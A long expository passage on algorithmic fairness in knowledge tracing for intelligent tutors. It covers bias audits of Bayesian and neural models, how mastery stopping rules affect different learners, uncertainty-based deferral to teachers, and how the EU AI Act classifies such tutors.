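1. Calculate ABROCA for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random, so that any real difference between the groups disappears, and calculate ABROCA again.
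3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled value is larger than the real one. If this happens in 10 of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01.

Answers from the same learner resemble each other, so it is safer to shuffle labels between learners than between individual answers.

The test rarely gives false alarms, but it often misses real differences. With 1,000 test answers split evenly between two groups, Borchers found that the method had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the groups' AUCs were at least 0.10 apart. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 answers weren't enough to reach 80%. A small study that finds no bias is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

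### Two audits of Bayesian knowledge tracing

Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, had much more data than that. They studied 5,856 learners who used MATHia in one school district in the northeastern United States, each of whom worked through about 1,400 problem steps on average. The overall AUC was 0.782, and every group came close to it:

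| Group | Learners | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 3,551 | 0.783 |
| Hispanic | 1,051 | 0.785 |
| White | 831 | 0.780 |
| Asian | 132 | 0.769 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 14 | 0.786 |
| English learners | 1,296 | 0.790 |
| Learners with special needs | 838 | 0.788 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 4,191 | 0.783 |
| Not economically disadvantaged | 1,665 | 0.779 |

The largest gap between two groups was 0.017, and one of them had only 14 learners. When the researchers combined characteristics to form groups such as Asian learners who were not English learners, the largest gap rose to 0.033, again involving a tiny group.

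The result is reassuring, but it comes from favourable conditions. Zambrano and colleagues point out that all the learners were in the same school district and that MATHia's developers have spent more than two decades adjusting its content to fit Bayesian knowledge tracing. AUC also doesn't measure whether the predictions for a group are too high or too low.

In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues used two years of MATHia data from 8,549 learners to compare "emerging readers", the quarter with the lowest estimated reading ability, with everyone else. Another model estimated reading ability from each learner's errors, attempts and hints in an introductory lesson, so the group may include learners who struggled with the software for reasons other than reading.

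| | Emerging readers | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Right on first attempt, 2021–22 | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Average prediction, 2021–22 | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| Right on first attempt, 2022–23 | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Average prediction, 2022–23 | 67.9% | 73.3% |

The errors were typically about the same size in both groups but differed in direction. In the first year, the model overestimated emerging readers by 2.1 percentage points and underestimated the others by 2.4, as one would expect from a model that uses the same parameters for everyone.

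The model predicted success about 7 to 8 points less often for emerging readers, but they did even worse than its average predictions implied. A tutor that trusted the model would therefore be a little more likely to move them on too early than to hold them back. Stinar and colleagues describe the model as slightly biased towards predicting lower knowledge for these readers, which is correct by statistical parity, the measure that compares how often a model predicts success for each group.

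The gap between the groups also varied widely by skill, which the averages don't show. On a skill labelled "apply exponent", the model predicted success about 41% of the time for emerging readers and 67% for the others, a parity gap of 26 points. On "identifying units" the gap was 17.5 points. These gaps could reflect real differences in performance, errors by the model, or both, and telling which would require the actual success rates on these skills. If items on exponents need more reading, weak readers will get more of them wrong, and the software will record this as weak mathematics. Stinar and colleagues suggest adding reading as a separate skill for such items, so that the model can separate weak reading from weak mathematics.

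The parity gap was smallest for "geometric transform", at under 1 point, but the model's AUC on that skill was 0.512, so its predictions barely separated any learner's right answers from wrong ones. The model probably looked fair because it predicted much the same for everybody.

### An audit of four neural networks

Until recently, nearly all such audits covered Bayesian knowledge tracing. In September 2026, Dang and colleagues published an audit of four other models: DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT. They used 15.9 million answers from Eedi and 166,875 assessment results from 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The Open University results were marks rather than right or wrong answers, so the researchers counted a mark of 70 or more as right.

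| Model | AUC, Eedi | ABROCA by free-meal eligibility, Eedi | ABROCA by gender, Eedi | ABROCA by gender, Open University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.019 |

All four networks were worse at ranking the answers of disadvantaged learners on Eedi. None of 200 random shuffles of learners' labels produced a gap as large as the real one. The difference in AUC was 0.023 for AKT and 0.018 for the other three, the same as the ABROCA (the area between the two groups' ROC curves). The curves therefore hardly crossed, and the networks did worse for disadvantaged learners at nearly every cutoff.

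Gender made almost no difference on Eedi. On the Open University data, the networks predicted women's results less well than men's. The audit included 44 tests, so about two would have looked significant by chance, but the gap remained significant for three of the four networks after correcting for the number of tests. Living in a deprived area made no detectable difference on the Open University data.

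The Open University findings are fragile because they depend on the mark at which work counts as right. With the university's own pass mark of 40, the gender gap roughly doubled, to between 0.032 and 0.039, and a gap by deprivation appeared. With a mark of 60, the gender gap was no longer significant. Each student also contributed only seven or eight test predictions, compared with well over a hundred on Eedi.

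### Why the most accurate model had the largest gap

AKT was the most accurate network on Eedi by about four percentage points, but it had the largest gap between economically disadvantaged learners and others. Its ABROCA was only 0.005 higher than DKT's, but the difference was consistent. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the learners and compared both models on each sample, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0025 to 0.0068. Retraining each model from three random starting points barely changed the results.

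Of the four networks, only AKT learns a difficulty value for each item. To test the effect of these values, Dang and colleagues removed them and left the rest of AKT unchanged (an ablation). The AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766, and ABROCA fell from 0.023 to 0.018, the same as for the other networks. The item values therefore accounted for both AKT's extra accuracy and its larger gap between groups.

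The item values in AKT raised the overall AUC by 4.1 points and widened the gap between groups by about half a point, so predictions for disadvantaged learners almost certainly improved too, by a little less than everyone else's. Dang and colleagues' statement that these learners "pay part of the bill" for AKT's accuracy is therefore misleading. Removing the item values would narrow the gap mainly by making predictions worse for both groups.

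It isn't clear why the item values helped one group more. The researchers suggest that different groups may have met different items, but they didn't test this. Some of the original 0.018 gap could arise because eligible learners' true chances of answering correctly vary less, which would lower their AUC under any model. Eligible learners also had shorter records, averaging 148 test answers compared with 180. *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich* treats learners with short histories as a neglected group in their own right. But both groups' records are long enough on average that the difference in length probably explains little of the gap on Eedi.

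### How large the gaps are

An AUC gap of 0.018 means the model ranks a right answer above a wrong one about 2 fewer times in every 100 comparisons for eligible learners than for the others. DKT lost about as much accuracy in a single year when Lee and colleagues tested it on later ASSISTments data. Dang and colleagues call the gaps small in absolute terms and don't claim that they harm learners. Showing harm would require a study of the decisions based on the predictions.

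The gaps look larger once a cutoff turns probabilities into decisions. With a cutoff of 0.5, the share of answers the networks predicted to be correct differed by about 11 percentage points between the two Eedi groups, and the larger of the gaps in hit rate and false-alarm rate was about 9 points. Eligible learners answer fewer items correctly, so the networks presumably predicted success for them less often. A tutor that offered help at every predicted mistake would then catch more of their real mistakes, but also interrupt them more often when they were about to get an item right. Part of the 9-point gap would remain even in a perfectly calibrated model, because the base rates differ. The audit didn't measure calibration within groups, so it can't show how large that part is.

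The gap between groups can be much larger on a single topic than overall. Dang and colleagues calculated ABROCA separately for 195 skills, using AKT on Eedi. The median was 0.029, compared with 0.018 when they shuffled the labels, so more than half of a typical skill's apparent gap could be noise. The highest value was 0.122, more than five times the overall figure. They found a significant gap for 39 skills, but this is an upper limit because they shuffled individual answers here instead of whole learners.

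All these figures cover only learners with known backgrounds. On Eedi, 71% of learners have no record of whether they were eligible for free meals, and the model's predictions could be better or worse for them.

Some software withholds a prediction when the model is too uncertain, and this can also affect groups unequally. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), three models tested on Eedi withheld about a fifth of their predictions. The share was 19–22% for girls, boys and learners of unspecified gender, but it was 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in Years 9 to 11. The paper attributes the difference between year groups to harder mathematics in the later years and doesn't consider it unfair. A school that asked teachers to review every withheld prediction would still have to plan for more work with older classes.

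### Attempts to close the gaps

Developers can try to correct a gap while training the model. Reweighting makes some answers count more than others:

weight = P(group) × P(result) / P(group and result)

With the Eedi base rates and group sizes, each right answer from an eligible learner would get a weight of about 1.11 and each wrong answer a weight of about 0.88. After weighting, both groups have the same success rate in the training data.

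Reweighting had almost no effect in either study that tried it. In the MATHia data, the parity gap on "apply exponent" went from 0.262 to 0.263. In the audit of neural networks, ABROCA stayed practically unchanged for every model. This isn't very surprising, because reweighting mostly pushes predictions up or down, while ABROCA depends on their order within each group. The models also don't receive a learner's group as an input, so they can't easily raise their predictions for one group alone.

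Adversarial training adds a second, smaller network that predicts a learner's group from the main network's hidden state, and trains the main network to make this prediction as difficult as possible. On Eedi, this lowered the AUC by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points without reducing ABROCA. On the Open University data, AKT's ABROCA by gender fell from 0.019 to 0.004, but mostly because its predictions became much worse, with AUC falling from 0.839 to 0.711.

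At full strength, the second network did no better than chance at identifying learners' groups, yet the gaps remained. Hiding learners' backgrounds from a model therefore doesn't ensure that it predicts equally well for every group. If one group's records are less informative, for instance because its members guess or rush more, predictions for that group will be worse whether or not the model can detect the group.

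Adding information about how learners answer might help more. Barrett, Day and Gal, in *Improving Model Fairness with Time-Augmented Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, found that Bayesian knowledge tracing was biased by income support and gender on public data. They suspected the cause was a slip rate that ignores how fast a learner answers. An earlier undergraduate dissertation, *An exploration of bias and fairness in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Day, 2023), describes an early version of the time-augmented model. In Eedi data from learners aged 12 and 13, those eligible for income support gave about 32% of the answers that took under a minute but 23% of the slower ones. If they were rushing, perhaps because they had less time or a noisier home, more of their mistakes would be slips.

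Day therefore multiplied the slip rate by 2.5 for answers that took less than a minute, by 1.5 for those that took one to two minutes, and by 0.5 for slower ones. Ana's nine-second mistake, for example, would lower her mastery probability from 0.80 to 0.60 instead of to 0.40.

To test the change, Day selected learners who had at some point answered several items in a row correctly on a topic. The first three rows of the table show the average mastery estimate for ineligible learners divided by the average for eligible learners, so 1 would mean equal treatment. The last three show the average squared difference between the estimate and whether the learner had ever managed such a run.

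| | Standard model | With response time |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, three in a row | 1.320 | 1.179 |
| Ratio, five in a row | 1.134 | 1.063 |
| Ratio, ten in a row | 1.098 | 1.057 |
| Error, three in a row | 0.227 | 0.176 |
| Error, five in a row | 0.142 | 0.147 |
| Error, ten in a row | 0.195 | 0.242 |

All three ratios moved towards 1, but this doesn't prove that response time was the reason. The new model gave higher estimates overall, and raising everyone's estimate by the same amount brings the ratio closer to 1. If two groups average 0.60 and 0.50, the ratio is 1.20, and adding 0.20 to both reduces it to 1.14. Day also replaced the parameters fitted to each topic with a single average set, and reports that this alone made the model fairer. The multipliers were chosen by hand, and Eedi records times only to the minute, so the model couldn't distinguish an answer that took 9 seconds from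 one that took 50. A better test would fit the same model with and without response time and compare calibration in each group.

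## How one rule can give groups of learners different outcomes

A model can predict two groups' answers equally well, and a teaching policy that acts on its estimates can still serve the groups unequally. Meng and colleagues found that the strongest quarter of learners advanced up to 3.26 times as often as the weakest. They point out that fairness researchers have mostly tried to improve the estimates and have paid less attention to the decisions based on them.

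### Three right answers in a row

Suppose a tutor ends practice after three right answers in a row. A learner who doesn't know the skill gets the first three items right with probability guess³, and one who knows it does so with probability (1 − slip)³.

| Learner | Passes on the first three items | Average items needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the skill, guess rate 0.10 | 0.001 | 1,110 |
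| Doesn't know the skill, guess rate 0.30 | 0.027 | 51 |
| Knows the skill, slip rate 0.10 | 0.73 | 3.7 |
| Knows the skill, slip rate 0.25 | 0.42 | 5.5 |

The higher guess rate might come from multiple-choice items, and the higher slip rate from slow readers who know the algebra but misread the question. Of 100 such readers, 58 would need more than three items, compared with 27 of 100 learners who slip less often.

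The learner gets many tries, so even a 2.7% chance of passing by luck adds up. Over ten items, a learner who never learns the skill has a 16% chance of passing if her guess rate is 0.30 and a 0.7% chance if it is 0.10.

Better predictions wouldn't change any of this, because the rule wouldn't use each learner's slip and guess rates even if the model had them exactly. A threshold on the mastery probability can allow for slips and guesses, but standard Bayesian knowledge tracing uses the same rates for everyone. It also uses a single learning rate, which causes a similar problem.

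### Slow and fast learners

Doroudi and Brunskill simulated learners who differed only in how fast they learned. Nobody knew the skill at the start, and everyone had slip and guess rates of 0.20. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill from each item, and fast learners had a 30% chance. The researchers fitted one Bayesian model to 200 learners, half of each kind, and got a learning rate of 0.096, which is too high for the slow learners and too low for the fast ones. They then ran 5,000 learners of each kind through several stopping rules:

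| Stopping rule | Slow learners released without the skill | Fast learners released without the skill | Unneeded items, slow | Unneeded items, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, mastery above 0.95 | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Each group's true parameters, mastery above 0.95 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
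| Additive Factors Model | 0.2% | 0.02% | 19.4 | 9.7 |

The three-in-a-row rule does worst because a slow learner answers an average of 20 items before learning the skill, while a fast learner answers about three. The slow learner therefore has far more chances to guess three correct answers in a row.

The shared model's gap of about five percentage points on one skill can grow over a course with many skills. If the same rates applied independently to 20 skills, 68% of slow learners would finish with at least one skill unlearned, compared with 6% of fast learners. The gap could then widen further in later topics that build on those skills.

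Giving everyone the same amount of practice would be much worse, because a tutor would have to give learners about 46 unneeded items on average to reduce the gap to the shared model's level.

Individual parameters nearly closed the gap, and Doroudi and Brunskill found that the remaining difference of one point wasn't systematic. But the gap narrowed partly because more fast learners left without the skill. The shared model had underestimated fast learners and so given them extra practice, which some of them needed.

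### When the model of learning is wrong

Individual parameters help only if the model describes learning correctly. In a second set of simulations, learners improved gradually, as the Additive Factors Model assumes. They began with about a 12% chance of a right answer on average, and each item added 0.05 to a slow learner's log-odds and 0.10 to a fast learner's. Doroudi and Brunskill measured the chance of a right answer at the moment each rule released a learner:

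| Stopping rule | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Bayesian model | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate Bayesian model for each group | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Three in a row | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Five in a row | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Additive Factors Model | 0.955 | 0.962 |

Fitting a separate Bayesian model to each group left the gap at 0.11, and both groups still left practice far too early. The mismatch had produced abnormally high slip rates, above 0.40, so a learner the model counted as having mastered the skill might get little more than half the items right. Slow learners probably did worse because they answered more items at each stage of partial knowledge, which gave them more chances of a lucky streak of correct answers.

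Corbett and Anderson had earlier found a similar pattern with real students. Their model, with parameters adjusted to each student, predicted that nearly all of them had mastered the material, but weaker students still scored lower on later tests.

The Additive Factors Model had several advantages in this test. It had generated the simulated learners, and the software re-estimated each learner's ability and learning rate after every answer. Its rule was also much stricter, requiring a predicted correctness of at least 0.95 on three items in a row. In the shared Bayesian model, a mastery probability of 0.95 corresponds to a predicted correctness of only 0.57. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the stricter rule.

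The first set of simulations is a better test of the Additive Factors Model, because the model was the wrong one for those simulated learners. It still released almost nobody too early, but it gave slow learners 19.4 unneeded items. Requiring five correct answers in a row did nearly as well with about half as many unneeded items. Much of the model's apparent fairness may therefore come from giving learners more practice than they need.

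### The most knowledge in the least time

Doroudi and Brunskill consider an outcome equitable if both groups end with the same knowledge, however long that takes. A tutor could meet this standard by giving everyone an enormous amount of practice, so they also count unneeded items. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, include time in the definition. Their ideal tutor teaches every learner all the skills in the fewest items possible for that learner.

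No real tutor can meet this standard, because it would have to identify the best policy for each learner before that learner's first answer. The definition still allows comparisons between policies. When two policies teach the same number of skills, one is more equitable than the other if it takes no longer for any learner.

To get closer to the ideal, the researchers propose Bayesian-Bayesian knowledge tracing, which treats the learner's parameters as unknown. The software starts with several possible sets of parameters, gives each a weight, and updates the weights after every answer:

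mastery = Σ P(knows the skill | parameters, answers) × P(parameters | answers)

Ana's first four answers were wrong, wrong, right and right. Under the slow and fast parameters from the simulations, her mastery probability is 0.59 if she is a slow learner and 0.96 if she is a fast one. If the two possibilities start with equal weights, her answers raise the weight on "fast" to 0.73, so the combined estimate is 0.73 × 0.96 + 0.27 × 0.59 = 0.86. With a threshold of 0.95, a tutor that used only the fast parameters would release her at this point. The combined estimate would keep her practising, and her next answer was wrong.

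Tschiatschek and colleagues tested the method on 400 simulated learners, half slow and half fast, with 20 skills to learn:

| Parameters used by the tutor | Skills learned, slow | Items, slow | Skills learned, fast | Items, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 97.6% | 493 | 99.9% | 184 |
| Fast | 64.2% | 289 | 97.2% | 121 |
| Shared | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
| Updated for each learner | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

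The updated parameters gave both groups the same results, and each group needed about as many items as with its own correct parameters. The method also worked fairly well for learners of medium speed, whom neither set of parameters described. They learned 94.2% of the skills, compared with 97.8% under the correct parameters.

### Equal predictions with unequal teaching

The same researchers then showed how a developer could make things worse by equalising predictive performance. They simulated two groups, both with a slip rate of 0.10. The first group had a guess rate of 0.40 and a learning rate of 0.10, while the second had a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.30. Each group's correct model had a different AUC, 0.739 for the first and 0.671 for the second, which might look unfair. A single model with different parameters brought both AUCs to about 0.67.

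| | Skills learned, first group | Items, first group | Skills learned, second group | Items, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model for each group | 96.1% | 308 | 96.4% | 105 |
| Single model with equal AUCs | 28.7% | 61 | 74.7% | 64 |

The single model's parameters explain the collapse. Its learning rate is 0.65, so its estimated probability of mastery reaches 0.95 at a learner's first right answer after the opening item. The first group guesses right 40% of the time, so most of its members leave without having learned the skill.

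The example is extreme, because with these parameters six wrong answers in a row would also take the estimate past 0.95. The model's learning rate exceeds the cap that van de Sande proposed, so a careful developer would reject the model. But checking AUCs alone would not reveal the problem.

### Whether learners differ this much in speed

These results come from simulated learners, partly because classroom experiments are expensive and may expose learners to poor teaching, as Noh and colleagues note. The size of the gaps depends on the assumption that fast learners are six times as likely as slow ones to learn from an item, and real differences in speed may be much smaller.

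Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, who work for the platform Campus AI, analysed 366,127 answers from 7,161 of its students in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026). They calculated that a student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge would need about 12 practice items to reach 80% correct on a skill, while one at the 75th would need about 3. The gap was smaller for learning speed, where a student at the 25th percentile would need about 8 items and one at the 75th about 7.

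The small difference in speed may partly reflect the method, which pulls each student's estimated rate towards the average when there is little data. The median student had practised only three skills. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* also found that such estimates depend heavily on which answers the researchers include. When they kept only each learner's first ten attempts at a skill, the estimated spread in learning rates more than doubled in the typical dataset, while the spread in starting knowledge barely changed. Most of a learner's 300 attempts may come after they have stopped improving, so a straight line through all of them measures something different from a line through the first ten. The paper does not settle how much learners differ in speed. It also warns that if software gives one group more practice, a comparison of the groups' learning rates may reflect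 the difference in practice instead.

### Equal practice or equal outcomes

Students who differ only in starting knowledge won't reach the same level with the same amount of practice. Based on the Campus AI figures, seven items each would bring the student at the 25th percentile to about 74% correct and the student at the 75th to about 84%. To reach 80%, the first student would need four times as much practice as the second.

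A school that wants equal outcomes has to find extra time for some learners or accept that those learners will cover fewer topics. *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) describes a classroom study in which students, on average, fell short of mastery with both versions of a tutor. It gives limited practice time as a likely reason why the redesigned version didn't raise learning gains.

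Extra practice may not be enough, either. Under the stricter rule in the ALEKS experiment, learners who began a topic with a wrong answer needed about 10 actions to master it, compared with 5 for those who began with a right one. The first group still remembered less later. Matayoshi and colleagues had no demographic data, so they couldn't test whether the difference was related to income, language or ethnicity.

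In the largest recent test of the three-in-a-row rule, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee to different versions of a mathematics program. Among students without an AI tutor, the rule added 4.6 questions and 6.7 minutes to the first exercise and raised the share who reached three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but it had no clear effect on a test a week later. Students who had both the rule and an AI tutor scored about three points higher on the question about that exercise than students who had only the rule, though the evidence for this gain is weak. The lack of a clear benefit from the rule alone suggests that a school could get two groups to pass it equally often and still leave a gap in what they learn.

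### Adaptive teaching in classrooms

Field evidence on whether adaptive software narrows gaps between learners is scarce and mixed. In the Taipei trial, beginners gained more than students with experience. Chung and colleagues also found a larger gain in less selective schools (0.17 standard deviations) than in more selective ones (0.04). Both differences would narrow existing gaps, but the reported p-values suggest that both could easily be due to chance.

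*Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026) compared two policies, one based on Bayesian knowledge tracing and the other on reinforcement learning, with a control group. Each policy had similar effects on students with low and high prior knowledge, so neither narrowed the gap between them much.

*Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) combined results from studies in American schools. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations in studies of the general population, 0.27 for low achievers, 0.27 for English learners and 0.30 for pupils in poverty, though the last two weren't statistically significant. Encouragingly, the effects were no smaller for disadvantaged pupils. But the figures come from different studies with different software, so they can't show how one rule affects different groups in the same class.

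### Learners with no history

Individual parameters help least when a learner is new. With only one skill to teach, the method of Tschiatschek and colleagues did no better for slow learners than the shared model (94.5% learned the skill, compared with 95.0% under the shared model). It did better only as learners worked through more skills.

A tutor can start from other information instead. The Taipei software based its first estimates on a survey and, where possible, on the student's results in earlier modules, using patterns from a pilot study. Tschiatschek and colleagues knew of no public dataset with such background information, so the approach is hard to test elsewhere. The first estimates can also be wrong for a learner unlike those in the pilot.

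A stricter rule doesn't require data on a learner's history. In the simulations, requiring five correct answers in a row instead of three cut the share of slow learners who moved on without the skill from 10.3% to 0.4%, but it also gave everyone about five more unneeded items per skill. The small benefit of the stricter rule in ALEKS suggests that real learners would gain less than the simulated ones.

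## Teacher review and legal duties

Tutoring software can withhold its least certain predictions and leave those decisions to a teacher. Researchers call withholding uncertain predictions "selective prediction" and handing the decision to a person "deferral".

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model might give Ana a 0.50 chance of answering the next item correctly because thousands of earlier learners had records like hers and half of them got it right. Her answer is then hard to predict, and more data wouldn't help much. The model might also predict 0.50 because its training data included hardly any learners like her, in which case more data could change the prediction a lot. Statisticians call the unpredictability of a single answer aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty about the model itself epistemic uncertainty.

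Monte Carlo dropout estimates the epistemic part of a prediction's uncertainty. Developers often train neural networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout normally ends with training. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software leaves it on and makes the same prediction many times, each time with a slightly different network. If the results differ widely, the prediction depends heavily on which units were active.

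The two kinds of uncertainty can be separated using entropy, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.693 for a coin toss:

H(p) = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

uncertainty about the model = H(average p) − average of H(p)

Here are four invented passes for each of two learners:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.48, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Average prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
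| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Unpredictability of the answer | 0.693 | 0.468 |
| Uncertainty about the model | 0.000 | 0.225 |

Each pass gives Ana about a 50% chance of answering correctly, but Ben's estimate varies from pass to pass. A teacher who saw only the averages would think the two cases were the same.

The split is approximate and depends on the dropout rate. Switching off half the units usually produces more spread than switching off a fifth, so a developer can't simply reuse one model's cutoff on the spread for another model.

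### Withholding a fifth of predictions

*Knowing When to Defer* describes a test of this method on DKT, SAKT and AKT. The researchers trained the networks on 11,994 Eedi learners and tested them on the last 100 answers of 1,493 other learners. They ran 100 passes for each prediction, ranked the predictions by how much the results varied between passes, and withheld the 20% that varied most.

With some predictions withheld, accuracy on the rest was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher than on the full set, and AUC was 1.9 to 2.4 points higher. The withheld predictions were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the rest, and 2.3 to 2.5 times as often on the hardest quarter of questions.

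These ratios sound better than they would feel in a classroom. The networks were right about 72% of the time before withholding anything. With an error ratio of 1.5, 1,000 predictions would divide like this:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | 596 | 204 |
| **Withheld** | 124 | 76 |

The method catches 76 of the 280 wrong predictions, compared with 56 for withholding predictions at random. The software still uses the other 204, nearly three quarters of the total.

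The network is right about 62% of the time on the cases it hands over. Handing them over improves the predictions only if teachers are right more often, and the study didn't test any teachers. Teachers may know things the log leaves out, such as that Ana was ill last week, but they may have less experience of the particular question. Some methods outside education train the software to identify cases where a human expert is likely to do better. The Eedi method uses only the network's own uncertainty.

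Workload is another obstacle. If 30 learners each answer 20 items in a lesson, the software makes 600 predictions and withholds 120 of them, more than any teacher could review while teaching. The researchers suggest other responses to an uncertain prediction, such as an easier diagnostic question or a short quiz on the skill. These seem more practical for routine decisions, because one more answer takes a minute of the learner's time and none of the teacher's.

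It is also unclear whether the method needs 100 passes. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the predictions most likely to be wrong are those nearest to 0.50, and software can find them in a single pass. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare dropout with a rescaled version of the network's own prediction. They did compare it with a two-parameter model of ability and difficulty, using each learner's first 30 answers to estimate ability. Withholding the cases nearest to 0.50 under that model raised the networks' AUC by only 0.41 to 0.46 points, about a fifth of the gain from dropout.

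They also tried to predict the networks' epistemic uncertainty from question difficulty, learner ability and how much of the curriculum the learner had covered. These three factors explained at most 23% of the variation in uncertainty. The researchers treat the rest as information that only the network can provide, but some of it could be random variation between passes. They trained each network from only one random starting point, so the study can't show how much of the uncertainty would reappear in a retrained network.

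### Less deferral for the weakest learners

The software withheld 16–17% of its predictions for the weakest quarter of learners. This was the lowest share for any quarter; the highest was 23%. The researchers call this fair because the software does not send struggling learners to teachers by default.

That is one reasonable meaning of fairness, but the result could also leave these learners with less help. If a teacher visited whenever the system withheld a prediction, the weakest learners would get the fewest visits. If withholding a prediction led only to a delay or an extra quiz, they would be better off than the others. Determining whether they are worse off requires a record of what happens after predictions are withheld, as well as the deferral rate.

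The researchers found that the networks often predict failure with high confidence on hard questions, and they warn that such predictions could harm particular learners. This confidence may be part of the reason the networks withhold fewer predictions for weak learners. A teacher would want to know about learners who seem likely to fail, so software that uses deferral should probably have a separate alert for them, however certain the prediction is.

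A fuller check would also compare errors among the predictions the software kept for each quarter of learners, because the software could defer equally often for every quarter and still make more mistakes for some.

The researchers acknowledge that they ran no classroom trial. Their results show that withholding some predictions improves the accuracy of the rest, but not that learners learn more or that teachers make better decisions.

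### When a teacher disagrees

Teachers can overrule some tutoring software, but in the Cognitive Tutor logs they did so in only 1–2% of sections. The override count doesn't show whether teachers agreed with the software, rarely checked it, or found the control awkward. A better study would show the estimate to some teachers but not others, then compare their decisions with the learners' results on a later test.

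An override is most useful when the teacher has evidence that the software lacks. Suppose Ana's mastery probability is 0.95 and she fails a two-step equation on the classroom whiteboard. With the slip and guess rates from Ben's example, that one answer should lower the estimate to 0.70, but the software can't make this update unless the teacher can enter the result. A button that only moves Ana forward or back changes the decision and leaves the estimate at 0.95.

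Hooshyar and colleagues cite research in which teachers spent significant time reviewing and fixing the output of language-model tools. A school that relies on teachers to catch errors has to budget for that time.

Teachers can also trust a dashboard more than its accuracy justifies. In Khan Academy's test, when SAKT predicted a wrong answer, the learner answered correctly about a third of the time. A teacher who sees the learner's recent answers beside each warning can judge whether it makes sense, which she can't do from a red or green label alone.

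### Letting learners see and challenge the estimate

Some tutors show learners their own estimates. Researchers call such a display an open learner model, and some versions let the learner dispute it.

Ana's fifth answer was wrong after nine seconds, and her final mastery probability was 0.78. If she disputes that answer as a typing error and the software deletes it, the estimate rises to 0.953. With a threshold of 0.95, the deletion would let her move on.

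A learner could call every mistake a typing error, so it is safer to keep the answer and offer more items. One more right answer would raise Ana's estimate from 0.78 to 0.946, and a second would take it past the threshold. Solving two more equations would therefore settle the dispute without anyone having to decide whether she is telling the truth.

Explaining an estimate to a learner is easier with Bayesian knowledge tracing than with a neural network. The software can show how each answer changed the estimate, using four parameters and a few lines of arithmetic. With deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network, removing one answer could also change the learner's estimates for unrelated skills. Developers can add methods that explain a network's prediction afterwards, but Hooshyar and colleagues report that several studies found these explanations partial or misleading.

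### When the EU counts a tutor as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest other duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 3 of Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admission or placement, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education that someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The second explicitly includes evaluations used to steer a person's learning.

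Read literally, that wording could cover almost any knowledge-tracing tutor, since the purpose of the estimate is to steer practice. Hooshyar and colleagues describe school education as a high-risk domain under the Act. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a learner improve during a course. Under the part on learning outcomes, only systems that contribute to a summative evaluation would be high-risk.

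Applied to Ana's tutor, the draft gives roughly these results:

| Use of the estimate | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Choosing her next equation or hint | Not high-risk |
| Showing her progress to her teacher | Not high-risk if it doesn't affect grades |
| Writing an end-of-unit report that her teacher uses for grading | High-risk |
| Recommending a beginner or advanced mathematics class | High-risk |
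| Helping her practise at home by her own choice | Not high-risk unless it leads to a recognised credential |

Mastery thresholds fall near the boundary of what the draft guidelines treat as high-risk. The draft says that systems that adjust difficulty to a student's performance should not be high-risk, but its discussion of education levels includes software that chooses the most suitable "course, programme, or training module" to follow next. Moving Ana to another set of equations looks like ordinary adaptive practice, while locking her out of the next module for a term looks more like a decision about her level. The final guidelines would be more useful if they specified when adaptive practice becomes a decision about a student's level.

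A tool that recommends class placements is classified as high-risk even if teachers can reject every recommendation. The European Commission points out that human involvement can't change what a system is intended to do.

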